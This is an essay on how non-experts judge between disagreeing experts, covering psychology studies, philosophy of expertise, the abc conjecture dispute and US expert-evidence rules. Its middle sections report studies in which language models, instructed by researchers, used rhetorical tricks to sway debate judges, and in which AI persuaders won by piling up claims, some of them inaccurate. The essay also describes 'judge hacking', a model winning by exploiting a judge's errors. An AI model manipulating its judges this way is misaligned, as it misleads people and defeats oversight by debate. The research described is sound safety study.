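A lay judge may not notice when an argument has gone over her head, because people often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower scores.

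People overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). This is a problem for lay judges because technical disputes are often about mechanisms. After reading the second engineer's report, the board member can say that water gets in, pressure builds up and a slab lifts, but she might get stuck if she had to write down why the drains would not relieve the pressure.

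The illusion replicates well. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants. It is less certain why explaining something reduces the illusion. The usual account is that people notice the gaps in their knowledge of the device. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) point to evidence that explaining a different phenomenon may work too, in which case the exercise may simply make people more modest. The board member could still benefit from writing out how the spillway works before the vote, but a drop in her confidence would not show her which step she had misunderstood.

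Easy access to answers may strengthen the illusion of understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system.

People who lack a skill also find it harder to recognise in others. *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) is best known for finding that people who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic placed themselves, on average, at about the 62nd percentile when they had scored at the 12th. The paper also tested how well people judge others, which is closer to the lay judge's problem. Several weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning invited back the students from the bottom and top quarters, gave each of them five other students' tests to grade, and asked how competent each of those students was. The poor performers graded less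 accurately. People need the same knowledge to answer a grammar question as to see that someone else has answered it correctly, much as Plato's Socrates argued about doctors.

Critics dispute how large the self-rating effect is. As an article in Scientific American points out, people in the bottom quarter outscore on average only 12.5 per cent of the group, so any estimate near the middle counts as a huge error. Regression to the mean also explains part of the effect, because some people score in the bottom quarter through bad luck, which makes their estimates look more inflated than they were. Researchers still disagree about how much it explains.

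These criticisms concern how people rank themselves, so they apply less directly to grading other people's work. But the grading study has its own limits, because grammar questions have fairly clear right answers and nobody was trying to persuade the graders.

### Rhetorical tricks in detective debates

Most of these experiments measured reactions to a text that nobody contradicted. An opponent might protect the judge by exposing weak reasoning. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges can still be manipulated when an opponent can reply.

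Liu and colleagues chose four short detective stories with known solutions. For each story, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original had most often thought guilty. Each model spoke three times, first to describe the scene, then to make its accusation, and finally to rebut the other side. Both models had the whole story, and neither could invent evidence. The judges knew the story only from what the models told them.

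Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four techniques, leaving the opponent's speeches unchanged:

- Anchoring exploits the tendency to judge later information by whatever came first.
- Verbosity makes the case longer and adds another supporting reason.
- Fallacies include attacking a position the opponent does not hold and offering two options when there are more.
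- Jargon adds professional-sounding language without adding evidence.

They applied each technique to the true side and the false side, in two versions each. Across four stories, this made 64 manipulated debates, plus one unaltered debate per story, for a total of 68.

Liu and colleagues had six language models judge the debates before any person saw them. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model changed its verdict toward the manipulated side and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version.

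The researchers recruited 400 people online and kept 369 after excluding those who failed a check on the story or read too fast. Each person judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the real culprit. The manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

The results by speaking order help explain what that number means. When the first speaker used a technique, 67 per cent of judges chose the first speaker. When the second speaker used one, 50 per cent still chose the first, a gap of 17 points. About half of that gap is the effect of one side using a technique, compared with a debate in which neither does.

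All four techniques seemed to help the side that used them, by an estimated 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. No single effect was statistically significant, since at most about 80 people judged debates with any one technique, and there was no evidence that the effects differed in size. The study is therefore evidence that judges are generally vulnerable to this set of techniques, but not that any particular one works.

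Only about 30 per cent of judges who read a manipulated debate correctly identified the manipulated side. These judges chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for other judges. Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. This looks like a larger effect than any of the manipulations had, but it is harder to interpret because the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. The difference could come partly from the stories, if the culprit was easier to identify in the first two, and four stories are too few to rule that out.

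Accuracy was roughly 52 per cent overall, barely better than chance, if about equal numbers of people judged each pair. The innocent suspects were deliberately plausible, which must have made the task harder. Judges whose written explanations concentrated on physical evidence, rather than on matters such as motive or opportunity, were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. Concentrating on physical evidence might be a useful habit, or that evidence may just have happened to point to the culprit in these stories.

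The stories required no specialist knowledge to understand why a muddy boot or a missing key might matter, so the judges faced an information gap, not a knowledge gap. The experiment therefore cannot measure how much a knowledge gap adds to the danger, and its 8.6-point result may not carry over to a dispute about toxicology or dams. Jargon and fallacies could well do more damage there, because the judge would be less likely to notice that a technical phrase was empty. Liu and colleagues also instructed the models to use these techniques, and did not test whether a model would learn them by itself if its training rewarded winning.

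Such learning would be a form of judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's regular errors, whether or not the claim is true. It could start as soon as, for example, longer answers won slightly more often than shorter ones.

### Picking the argument that works

An advocate with many arguments to choose from can mislead a judge even if each argument is unlikely to persuade her. Suppose he has 20 arguments for a false claim, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of persuading her. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, so there is about an 88 per cent chance that at least one would persuade her.

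Advocates who can choose their arguments can mislead even a judge who does well with arguments that reach her at random. Say she accepts 50 per cent of arguments for true claims and only 10 per cent of arguments for false ones. Being convinced by one random argument should multiply her odds that the claim is true by 5. If advocates for both kinds of claim can find whichever of 20 arguments works on her, she will be convinced of nearly every true claim and 88 per cent of the false ones. Although she judges each argument as well as before, being convinced should now multiply her odds by only about 1.14, the same factor as for a lay judge who finds false arguments almost as convincing as true ones.

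The calculation overstates the advocate's chances in two ways. Arguments for the same false claim often fail for the same reason, so a judge who sees through one may see through several. If all 20 succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 10 per cent. The advocate also has to find the argument that works. He could try them in turn on the judge, but she may grow suspicious after the first few failures. He could test them beforehand on similar people, as lawyers do with practice juries, but what persuades a test audience may not persuade her.

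AI systems make it easy to test many arguments and keep the ones that persuade. Liu and colleagues did this on a small scale, regenerating debates until a simulated judge changed its verdict. Training on human ratings does something similar on a much larger scale. A judge who sees only the arguments that were kept may mistake them for a fair sample.

### More claims than a person can check

The strongest recent evidence about AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with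 the change after a neutral chat on a non-political subject.

AI systems moved people about 8 points further than ordinary online workers did. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence over the control group, and canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

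The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly. The unrestricted AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

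The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the unrestricted AI about 37. Across the 13 groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the average number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. These are correlations between group averages, and the number of claims rises with length and speed. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

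Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Each claim might add a little, people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that persuades a particular person. The last is the selection calculation again. If each claim had a 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of persuading someone, a list of 12 claims would persuade them about 22 per cent of the time and a list of 37 about 53 per cent.

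Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned about as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue beforehand, at 7.0 points for those at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 for those at the 75th.

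These experiments measured changes of opinion on policy questions that mostly have no agreed correct answer, so a person who changed their mind was not necessarily misled. Accuracy also varied widely, and some models were more accurate than the human persuaders. The effects faded over time. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a juror or board member votes soon after hearing the argument and may not get to vote again.

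Nobody in these conversations argued the other side. An opponent could challenge the false claims, but refuting a claim usually takes longer than making one. If the first engineer sent the board 37 reasons to leave the spillway alone, his rival would have to choose which to answer, and the board member could not tell whether the rival had skipped the others because they were trivial or because they were right.

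## Choosing which expert to believe

The board member cannot tell from the two reports whether the spillway is sound, and either engineer may know how to make a weak case look strong. She can ask a different question, which is whose opinion is more likely to be right. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to answer it:

- the arguments the experts give, and how they deal with each other's
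- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who can judge expertise think of them, including the degrees and licences they hold
- their interests and biases
- their track record, meaning how often they have been right before

Goldman does not claim that the list is complete, and he gives no rule for combining the items. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, point out that the list resembles the checks that the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people already apply to what others tell them, such as asking how many people agree and whether the speaker has been right before. But they knew of no systematic empirical account of how novices choose between experts, so most of the debate rests on argument and examples.

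### Reading the exchange

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot check it from her own knowledge, and exoteric if she can. For the board member, the claim that a trickle of this size means healthy drains is esoteric, while the date of the last flood is exoteric. Experts' arguments contain many esoteric statements, so she will rarely have what Goldman calls direct justification, which requires good reason to believe the premises and to think they support the conclusion.

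She may still get indirect justification by watching how the engineers perform against each other. Suppose that at a public hearing the second engineer replies to every point the first one makes, while the first never replies to the objection about water pressure. She cannot tell whether the replies are correct, but one good explanation of the pattern is that the second engineer knows more about spillways and is therefore more likely to be right.

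But the pattern has other explanations. A good lawyer may have prepared the second engineer. Goldman accepts that quick, smooth answers are a doubtful sign of expertise, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who thinks demeanour is especially untrustworthy where people pay high prices for it, as in adversarial courts. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

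Thomas Grundmann's *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* describes a German case. In late 2018 the country's society of lung specialists reviewed about 400 papers and concluded that nitrogen oxides harm old and ill people even below the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a lung doctor, published a reply with more than a hundred co-signatories. He argued that if such small amounts were toxic, smokers, who inhale far higher concentrations, would die within months. In January 2019 he met the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann on a television talk show. Köhler was quick and had common sense on his side, while Wichmann argued awkwardly and kept citing numbers and studies. Press reports the next day described a baffled audience and gave Köhler a slight advantage.

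Both men were professors, but Wichmann did research on nitrogen oxides and Köhler did not. Most scientists in the field agreed with Wichmann, and a viewer could have learned all this from Wikipedia. Grundmann concludes that performance in debate should count for almost nothing. That may be too strong, because Goldman's test is which expert leaves objections unanswered, and the viewers seem to have reacted mainly to the experts' manner. But a novice who tries to apply this stricter test may have trouble telling a reply from an evasion. Failing to answer an objection probably counts most against an expert who has had weeks to reply in writing, though even then he may have thought the objection too silly to answer.

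### How much agreement adds

The board could consult more engineers instead of listening longer to the same two. Suppose the spillway is equally likely to be sound or unsafe, and each engineer is right 70 per cent of the time. Three engineers inspect it separately and all call it sound. The chance of this is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343, if the spillway is sound, and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027, if it is unsafe. The probability that it is sound is therefore 0.343 ÷ (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93 per cent.

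If the second and third engineers copy the first, they will agree with him whether he is right or wrong. Their agreement therefore gives the board no new evidence, and the probability that he is right stays at 70 per cent.

Goldman proves a more general result, which covers people who copy only some of the time. With odds defined as before, and two experts who both accept a claim,

odds after both opinions = odds before × (chance the first accepts it if true ÷ chance he accepts it if false) × (chance the second agrees with him if it is true ÷ chance the second agrees with him if it is false)

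The last factor is 1 for anyone who is equally likely to follow the first expert whether he is right or wrong, even if that person follows him only 40 per cent of the time. The second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the first is right. Suppose an engineer reviews the first report and would endorse 90 per cent of correct reports and 60 per cent of mistaken ones. His endorsement multiplies the odds that the report is correct by 1.5, which raises the probability from 70 to about 78 per cent.

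Counting the experts on each side can therefore give the wrong answer. Say five engineers call the spillway sound, but four of them signed the fifth one's report without checking it. Two others, working separately, call it unsafe. If each engineer is right 70 per cent of the time when they do their own work, the five count as one opinion against two, and the spillway is 70 per cent likely to be unsafe. Similarly, Goldman wouldn't think a novice should believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on the leaders of their movement.

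Experts can also fail to be independent without copying one another. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines two methods of telling a chick's sex, one based on how it moves its head and the other on how it struts. Each is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody misapplies either. One person uses the first method and judges a chick female. Millions use the second and judge it male. An onlooker should consider the two answers about equally likely, since the millions have all repeated the same test. Engineers who all run the same software on the same measurements are in much the same position.

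Barnett suggests that one opinion depends on another to the extent that someone who knows the second can predict the first. The board member can therefore ask whether each engineer took his own measurements, whether they used the same method, and whether anyone had read the first report before writing his own. The engineers can answer these questions without teaching her any hydraulics.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues against Goldman that a dependent opinion can add something, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger group of experts. Two engineers who trained under the same professor share many assumptions, but either may notice that the other has misread a gauge, so the second opinion adds something even by Goldman's own formula. If the professor taught them both a mistaken rule, though, their agreement on any point that depends on the rule adds very little.

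Even copying can be informative. Barnett discusses an example in which a student, Chad, copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that if Chad thought about whom to copy, his choice is evidence that Beth is reliable. Similarly, suppose the board member thinks an unfamiliar engineer is equally likely to be good or poor. Good engineers are right 90 per cent of the time and poor ones half the time, so the engineer's verdict is 70 per cent likely to be right. A second engineer never visits the dam, but he looks into the first one's past work, and he would endorse 80 per cent of good engineers and 20 per cent of poor ones. His endorsement raises the chance that the first engineer is good from 50 to 80 per cent, and the chance that the first engineer's verdict is right from 70 to 82 per cent.

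However many people vouch for the first engineer, their support alone can't make his verdict more than 90 per cent likely to be right, because that is how often a good engineer is right. Independent inspections that agree with his can raise the probability above 90 per cent.

Goldman thinks a novice may often presume that scientists' views have some independence, because scientists are supposed to criticise one another. Levy doubts that a novice can tell how much. Scientists rely on colleagues' measurements, theories and judgments about which lines of research are dead ends. Most of this reliance is proper, and only someone who knows the field can see where it becomes excessive. People who reject a consensus know this, so they often concede that most experts disagree with them but allege groupthink, as climate contrarians do.

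### Credentials and motives

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. A university or licensing body awards them when its examiners think a candidate has mastered the methods and accepts the basic facts of the field. The board member can look them up in minutes. In a 2011 article, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed ranking experts by their credentials. According to Levy, her ranking puts people with a first degree lowest, then those with a doctorate, then those who do research in the field, and finally those who have won major grants and prizes.

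Ranking experts by their credentials will usually expose someone with no relevant training. It helps much less in a long-running dispute, where both sides can generally find well-qualified people. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, lent his name to campaigns that cast doubt on established science. Credentials may also be out of date. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, who was a famous virologist before he denied that HIV causes AIDS.

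A credential also covers only one field, and a novice may not know where the field ends. William Happer, a physicist, denies that people are causing climate change. The philosopher Johnny Brennan considers him an outsider to climate science, but asks how a novice is supposed to know that. Levy thinks this is even harder for a novice to judge than Brennan suggests, because climate science depends on physics.

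Novices can often discover an expert's interests more easily than anything else about him. Goldman argues that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence that the other is, and nothing else to go on, she should trust the second one more. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies.

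Bias may not explain all of the difference, since companies may mainly fund studies of drugs that already look promising. But a favourable conclusion from a company's study is weaker evidence than one from a non-profit's, and an unfavourable conclusion is probably stronger evidence. By the same reasoning, an engineer whose firm would win the repair contract is more credible than usual when he says no repair is necessary, because he is speaking against his own interest.

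Looking at experts' interests helps a novice less when both experts have something to gain. Levy notes that many scientists depend on grants for their salaries and all of them want prestige, so a doubter can accuse the mainstream of the same corruption that the mainstream sees in him. The usual reply is that a scientist who overturned a consensus would become famous. Levy answers that gathering the evidence to overturn a theory as broad as human-caused climate change would take years and the help of many laboratories, and that help might be hard to get if the mainstream were corrupt. He doesn't believe it is, but he thinks a novice would struggle to rule it out. Goldman adds that a whole field may exaggerate its findings to attract money, and asking more of its members would not reveal the problem.

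### Track record

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. To use it, she has to know which of the expert's past answers were right. She can sometimes find out without expertise, because a statement that only experts can judge at one time ("esoteric") may be one that novices can judge later ("exoteric"). In 2000, an ordinary person could not say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on that day will know. Someone who repeatedly makes such predictions and turns out to be right must know something that others do not.

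A novice can judge repairs in the same way. The owner of a broken air conditioner does not know how to fix it but can tell when it works again. These successes are unlikely to be lucky guesses, because a doctor choosing a medicine has thousands of options. Once a novice has identified a few real experts this way, she can place some trust in the people they train or recommend.

Comparing experts by their yes-or-no verdicts takes many more cases. An engineer who is right 70 per cent of the time has about a 15 per cent chance of getting at least nine out of ten verdicts right. One who is right 90 per cent of the time has about a 26 per cent chance of getting eight or fewer right. Ten past inspections would often fail to show which engineer was better, and dam engineers may not have ten past verdicts that a flood has tested. The better engineer may also have the worse record if owners bring him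 their most difficult dams.

Goldman admits that novices only occasionally have access to track records. A juror cannot look up how often each witness has been right. Grundmann adds that historians, philosophers and mathematicians make few predictions that could be checked this way.

Levy points out that a novice may see only part of an expert's track record. If new brake pads work, a novice can tell that the mechanic knows how to fit them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Experts may also disagree about what counts as success. Epidemiologists and economists still dispute whether the benefits of the Covid lockdowns outweighed the costs, so a novice can't use the lockdowns to judge their track records.

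### Fields where only an expert can recognise one

In some fields, a novice may never see a result she can judge for herself. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field obvious if it produces successes or failures that an average adult can recognise. Aeronautical engineering is obvious because planes rarely crash. That record gives a passenger reason to trust the profession's licences, even if she cannot follow the calculations. A field is subtle if outsiders have no such test. Nguyen's examples include abstract expressionist painting and number theory, where he says he could not tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage.

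In a subtle field, outsiders can't directly tell who the experts are, but they can sometimes check the field through an obvious one that depends on it. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, for example, and anybody can see whether a reactor works. A cognitive island is a subtle field with no such link to an obvious one, so only someone who already has the expertise can recognise it in others. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples. Other fields may come close for a time, as high finance perhaps did before the mortgage crash, and he suggests calling these "cognitive swamps".

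Nguyen argues that expert advice can be useful even in fields where it takes skill to recognize an expert, because people with some skill can use it to find advisers and improve. Other philosophers have concluded that advice in these fields is useless, since only novices need it and they can't find it. Nguyen warns that the same process can also make people worse. Someone with bad moral judgment will probably choose a bad moral adviser, whose advice will make their judgment worse and lead them to an even worse adviser. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

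The water board has some evidence of how reliable engineers are, because the public can see whether dams hold or fail. The profession's good record is a reason to trust licensed engineers in general, but it doesn't help the board choose between these two, because both are licensed.

### Whether the criteria need expertise too

Levy's main claim applies well beyond islands. He thinks that Goldman's criteria identify real signs of reliability and that people already use them. But he argues that in the disputes where novices most need help, using the criteria well requires the expertise they were supposed to replace. A person must understand how the field works to know whether experts are too dependent on one another, whether funding has corrupted the research, or whether a past prediction really succeeded.

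Levy compares the novice with an epistemic trespasser, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's term for an expert who judges questions in someone else's field. A virologist who judges the economics of lockdowns is usually unreliable, despite years of scientific training. Levy argues that a novice who decides which economist to believe is at least as unreliable.

Levy thinks people use the criteria to extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust a professor at one of them. Someone who considers those universities corrupt will look for credentials from institutions she trusts, and she may check them just as carefully, so telling her to check credentials won't help. Levy would rather change what novices see, so that reliable sources become easier to find and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. He compares this with the trade associations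 and stock exchanges that grew up when buyers could no longer know every seller personally. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, also argues that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts.

Anderson is more hopeful, at least about citizens who can use the internet and do basic research. As Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo describe her argument, such people can judge whom to believe about climate change, partly by finding that deniers avoid peer review and do not argue rationally with their critics. Conduct like this is easier to check than the science. A novice can see that a writer keeps repeating a claim after a refutation is published and never mentions the refutation, even if the novice cannot tell whether the refutation is correct. Anderson thinks the larger problem is that people lose the inclination to check.

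Brennan is more cautiously optimistic. He recommends that novices examine their own thinking as well as the expert's, for example by asking how they came to trust one expert. This might have helped the German viewers if they had noticed that they liked Köhler because he was quick. It would probably help less if someone trusts the wrong institutions, feels they have good reason to, and has never noticed being let down.

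In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue instead that ordinary people know a great deal about their own society and can sometimes use that knowledge to judge a technical matter soundly. A person who knows no nuclear physics can know that cold fusion failed, because she knows how scientists behave when they accept a discovery and has seen that they did not accept this one. Levy would presumably reply that she has to trust whoever told her how scientists reacted. She does, but that is easier than judging an experiment, and for many questions reports of a settled consensus are hard to fake.

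Levy's best evidence comes from disputes that last for decades, often because one side pays people to imitate expertise. He says that when a criterion gives a clear answer, people usually apply it and the dispute ends. The disputes that remain are the ones where the criteria have failed, so they are a poor guide to how often the criteria succeed. For example, a board that asks two engineers about a spillway may find within an hour that one of them has a stake in the contract, has never worked on a spillway, and has never visited the site.

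### The abc dispute

The criteria can fail to give a clear answer even when, so far as outsiders can tell, nobody is deceiving anyone. This happened in a dispute in number theory over the abc conjecture, which Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser formulated in the 1980s. The conjecture concerns sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers that have no common factor. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, and their product is 330. Occasionally the product is smaller than c, as for 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5 and their product is 30. The conjecture is that for any exponent greater than 1, however close to 1, only finitely many sums have a c larger than the product raised to that exponent.

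In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, posted four papers, more than 500 pages long together, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The proof relied on a theory of his own that almost no one else had studied. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German number theorists, spent several days discussing the papers with him in Kyoto in March 2018. They then circulated a report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, arguing that the proof has a gap at Corollary 3.12 in the third paper that small changes could not repair. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory by treating certain copies of mathematical objects as identical when the theory has to keep them distinct.

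Each side has answered the other in detail, so the exchange gives an outsider little to infer from. Both sides also have excellent credentials. Scholze won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2018, and Mochizuki had made his name in the 1990s by proving an important conjecture of Alexander Grothendieck's. The disputed proof has no outward test of the kind Nguyen describes, because no machine or bridge depends on it. Computers can search for sums with an unusually large c, but such a search could not show whether Mochizuki's argument works, because the conjecture could be true even if his proof is wrong.

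Most number theorists side with Scholze and Stix and do not accept the proof. But few have worked through all of it, and some presumably rely on the 2018 report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The agreement among Mochizuki's smaller group of supporters is also hard to weigh. Erica Klarreich reported in Quanta Magazine in 2018 that, according to one of them, Ivan Fesenko, between 12 and 18 mathematicians had studied the proof in depth and believed it. She also quoted a critic, Brian Conrad, as saying that only people in Mochizuki's circle had vouched for it. Those people may accept the proof because they have done the work that others haven't, or they may be the only ones left because those who doubted it stopped working on it. An outsider can't tell which from the small number of supporters, since both explanations would produce it.

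The reviewers' verdict does not help much. Mochizuki's papers appeared in 2021 in a journal that his own institute runs and he edits. Other editors handled the papers and he took no part in the decision, but readers who could not judge the argument themselves had reason to question the review's independence. Kirti Joshi, an American mathematician who took up the theory, later claimed that Scholze and Stix's objection failed but that Mochizuki's argument was incomplete, and offered his own way to complete it. Neither side accepted this.

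More opinions may not settle such a question in a field with so few qualified judges. An alternative is to write the proof in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. Mochizuki himself supported trying this in 2025. Nobody had produced a machine-checked version of the disputed step by the end of that year, though this may have changed during 2026. If a computer checked a complete proof of the abc conjecture from standard axioms, outsiders would no longer have to choose between the experts. A failed attempt would settle much less, because Mochizuki could say that the translators had misunderstood the theory too.

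## Putting opposing experts before a lay court

A court has to reach a verdict, while number theorists can leave the abc conjecture unsettled for as long as they like. The court often asks people with no knowledge of the field to choose between the experts. To make that easier, judges can keep weak testimony from the jury, let the other side's lawyer and expert expose it, appoint an expert who works for neither side, or hear the rival experts together.

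### Deciding what the jury may hear

American judges screen expert witnesses before jurors hear them, partly because, as Saks notes, lawyers have long feared that jurors give experts too much weight. A witness must first qualify as an expert. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low bar, since skill or experience can count as much as a degree, and Dillon lists gang slang among the subjects courts have accepted. But judges sometimes define an expert's field narrowly, and one court would not let an expert on paved-road bicycle races testify about mountain bike races.

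Lay judges find it hard to decide whether an expert's method is sound. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington excluded evidence from an early lie detector that measured blood pressure, because specialists had not generally accepted the technique. A judge who applies the *Frye* test finds out what the field thinks of a method and defers to that view instead of evaluating the method herself.

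To apply a general acceptance test, a judge has to decide who belongs to the field. If she asks only people who compare bite marks for a living, she will find that bite-mark comparison is generally accepted. She also has to decide how much agreement is enough. Dillon points out that requiring near-unanimity keeps out well-supported new science. In civil cases this mostly hurts plaintiffs, who have to prove their claims. A looser standard lets in more "junk science".

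The Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a case about whether a drug had caused birth defects. Judges must now assess for themselves whether a method is reliable. The Court suggested asking whether the method can be tested and has been, how often it gives wrong answers, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether the field accepts it. Chief Justice Rehnquist complained that this would turn judges into "amateur scientists". Later rulings let judges examine an expert's conclusions as well as the methods, and required them to assess engineers and other technical witnesses in the same way. Many states have followed *Daubert*, though some still use *Frye*.

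An amendment to Rule 702 in December 2023 made the judge's duty more explicit. The side that calls an expert must now show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough facts, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Suppose the two spillway engineers ended up in court, and one had calculated the pressure under the floor with a formula tested only on much smaller channels. Before the amendment, some judges would have let him testify and left the jury to decide how much that mattered. Under the amended rule, the judge should exclude the opinion unless the engineer's side can show that the formula probably works for a spillway of this size.

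Some judges seem not to have changed their practice. A lawyer with a strongly opinionated blog, Schachtman Law, complains that courts still cite a permissive 1984 decision, and gives a February 2026 example from a federal appeals judge.

### How well judges screen

*Daubert* required judges to assess the science itself instead of asking what scientists think of it. In 2001, Sophia Gatowski and her colleagues published a survey of 400 state judges that tested whether they could do this. As Dillon reports, 88 per cent called falsifiability a useful guide to reliability. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Only about 6 per cent of the judges clearly understood this, and 35 per cent clearly did not. One judge, apparently taking the term to mean faked, said he "would want to know if the evidence was falsified".

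The judges did no better on error rates, which 91 per cent considered useful but only 4 per cent clearly understood. They could ask the interviewer to define any of the terms, but only one of the 400 asked what an error rate was. Some experts do not know either. *Up to the courts* (Skene, 2018) quotes a judge who asked an expert for his method's error rate. The expert said it was zero, because every defendant he had testified against had been convicted.

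A judge might apply an idea correctly without being able to define it, so Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff tested judges' decisions directly. Kovera describes the experiment in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. Judges read about a psychologist whom one side wanted to call as a witness in a workplace sexual harassment case, and the researchers varied how well he had designed his study. According to Dillon, the design's quality made no significant difference to whether judges would admit his testimony.

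Case records suggest that *Daubert* changed what lawyers do more than what judges admit. Dillon cites a RAND study of 399 rulings in civil cases between 1980 and 1999, which found that judges excluded more expert testimony in the four years after *Daubert*, then less. Lawyers challenged experts more often throughout. These figures may understate *Daubert*'s benefit, since lawyers may have stopped hiring the weakest experts, who would then never appear in the rulings.

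Courts still admit some unreliable methods. Martire (2023), in *In What Way Are You Qualified*, notes that American courts continue to accept bite-mark comparisons, although a panel of presidential science advisers found in 2016 that the technique was far from accurate or repeatable. She also cites the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people and reports that misapplied forensic science contributed to more than half of the wrongful convictions exposed by DNA evidence in the United States.

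Judges are probably no better than jurors at deciding a case after hearing the testimony. Dillon describes a study by Valerie Hans in which judges and mock jurors answered 11 questions about DNA evidence. Both groups averaged between eight and nine correct answers. They differed significantly on only three questions, with judges doing better on two and jurors on one.

### What jurors notice by themselves

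If a weak study reaches the jury, jurors may still notice what is wrong with it. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2008), in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias*, tested this with 248 people eligible for jury service. Each read a summary of a trial in which an expert described a study he had done. Some read about a sound study and the rest about one with a serious flaw:

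- It had no control group, so there was nobody to compare the participants with.
- It had a confound, meaning that the groups differed in some other way that could explain the result.
- The experimenter could have influenced the result because of what he expected to find.

People rated the expert's evidence lower when the study lacked a control group, but not when it had either of the other flaws. Even the missing control group did not change their verdicts. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) reports a similar experiment with 223 people and a simulated child sexual abuse case, in which again only the missing control group lowered ratings of the evidence.

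Jurors may notice a missing control group because they need no special training to ask "compared with what?" To find a confound, they have to think of another cause that the expert did not mention, which is difficult without knowing the field.

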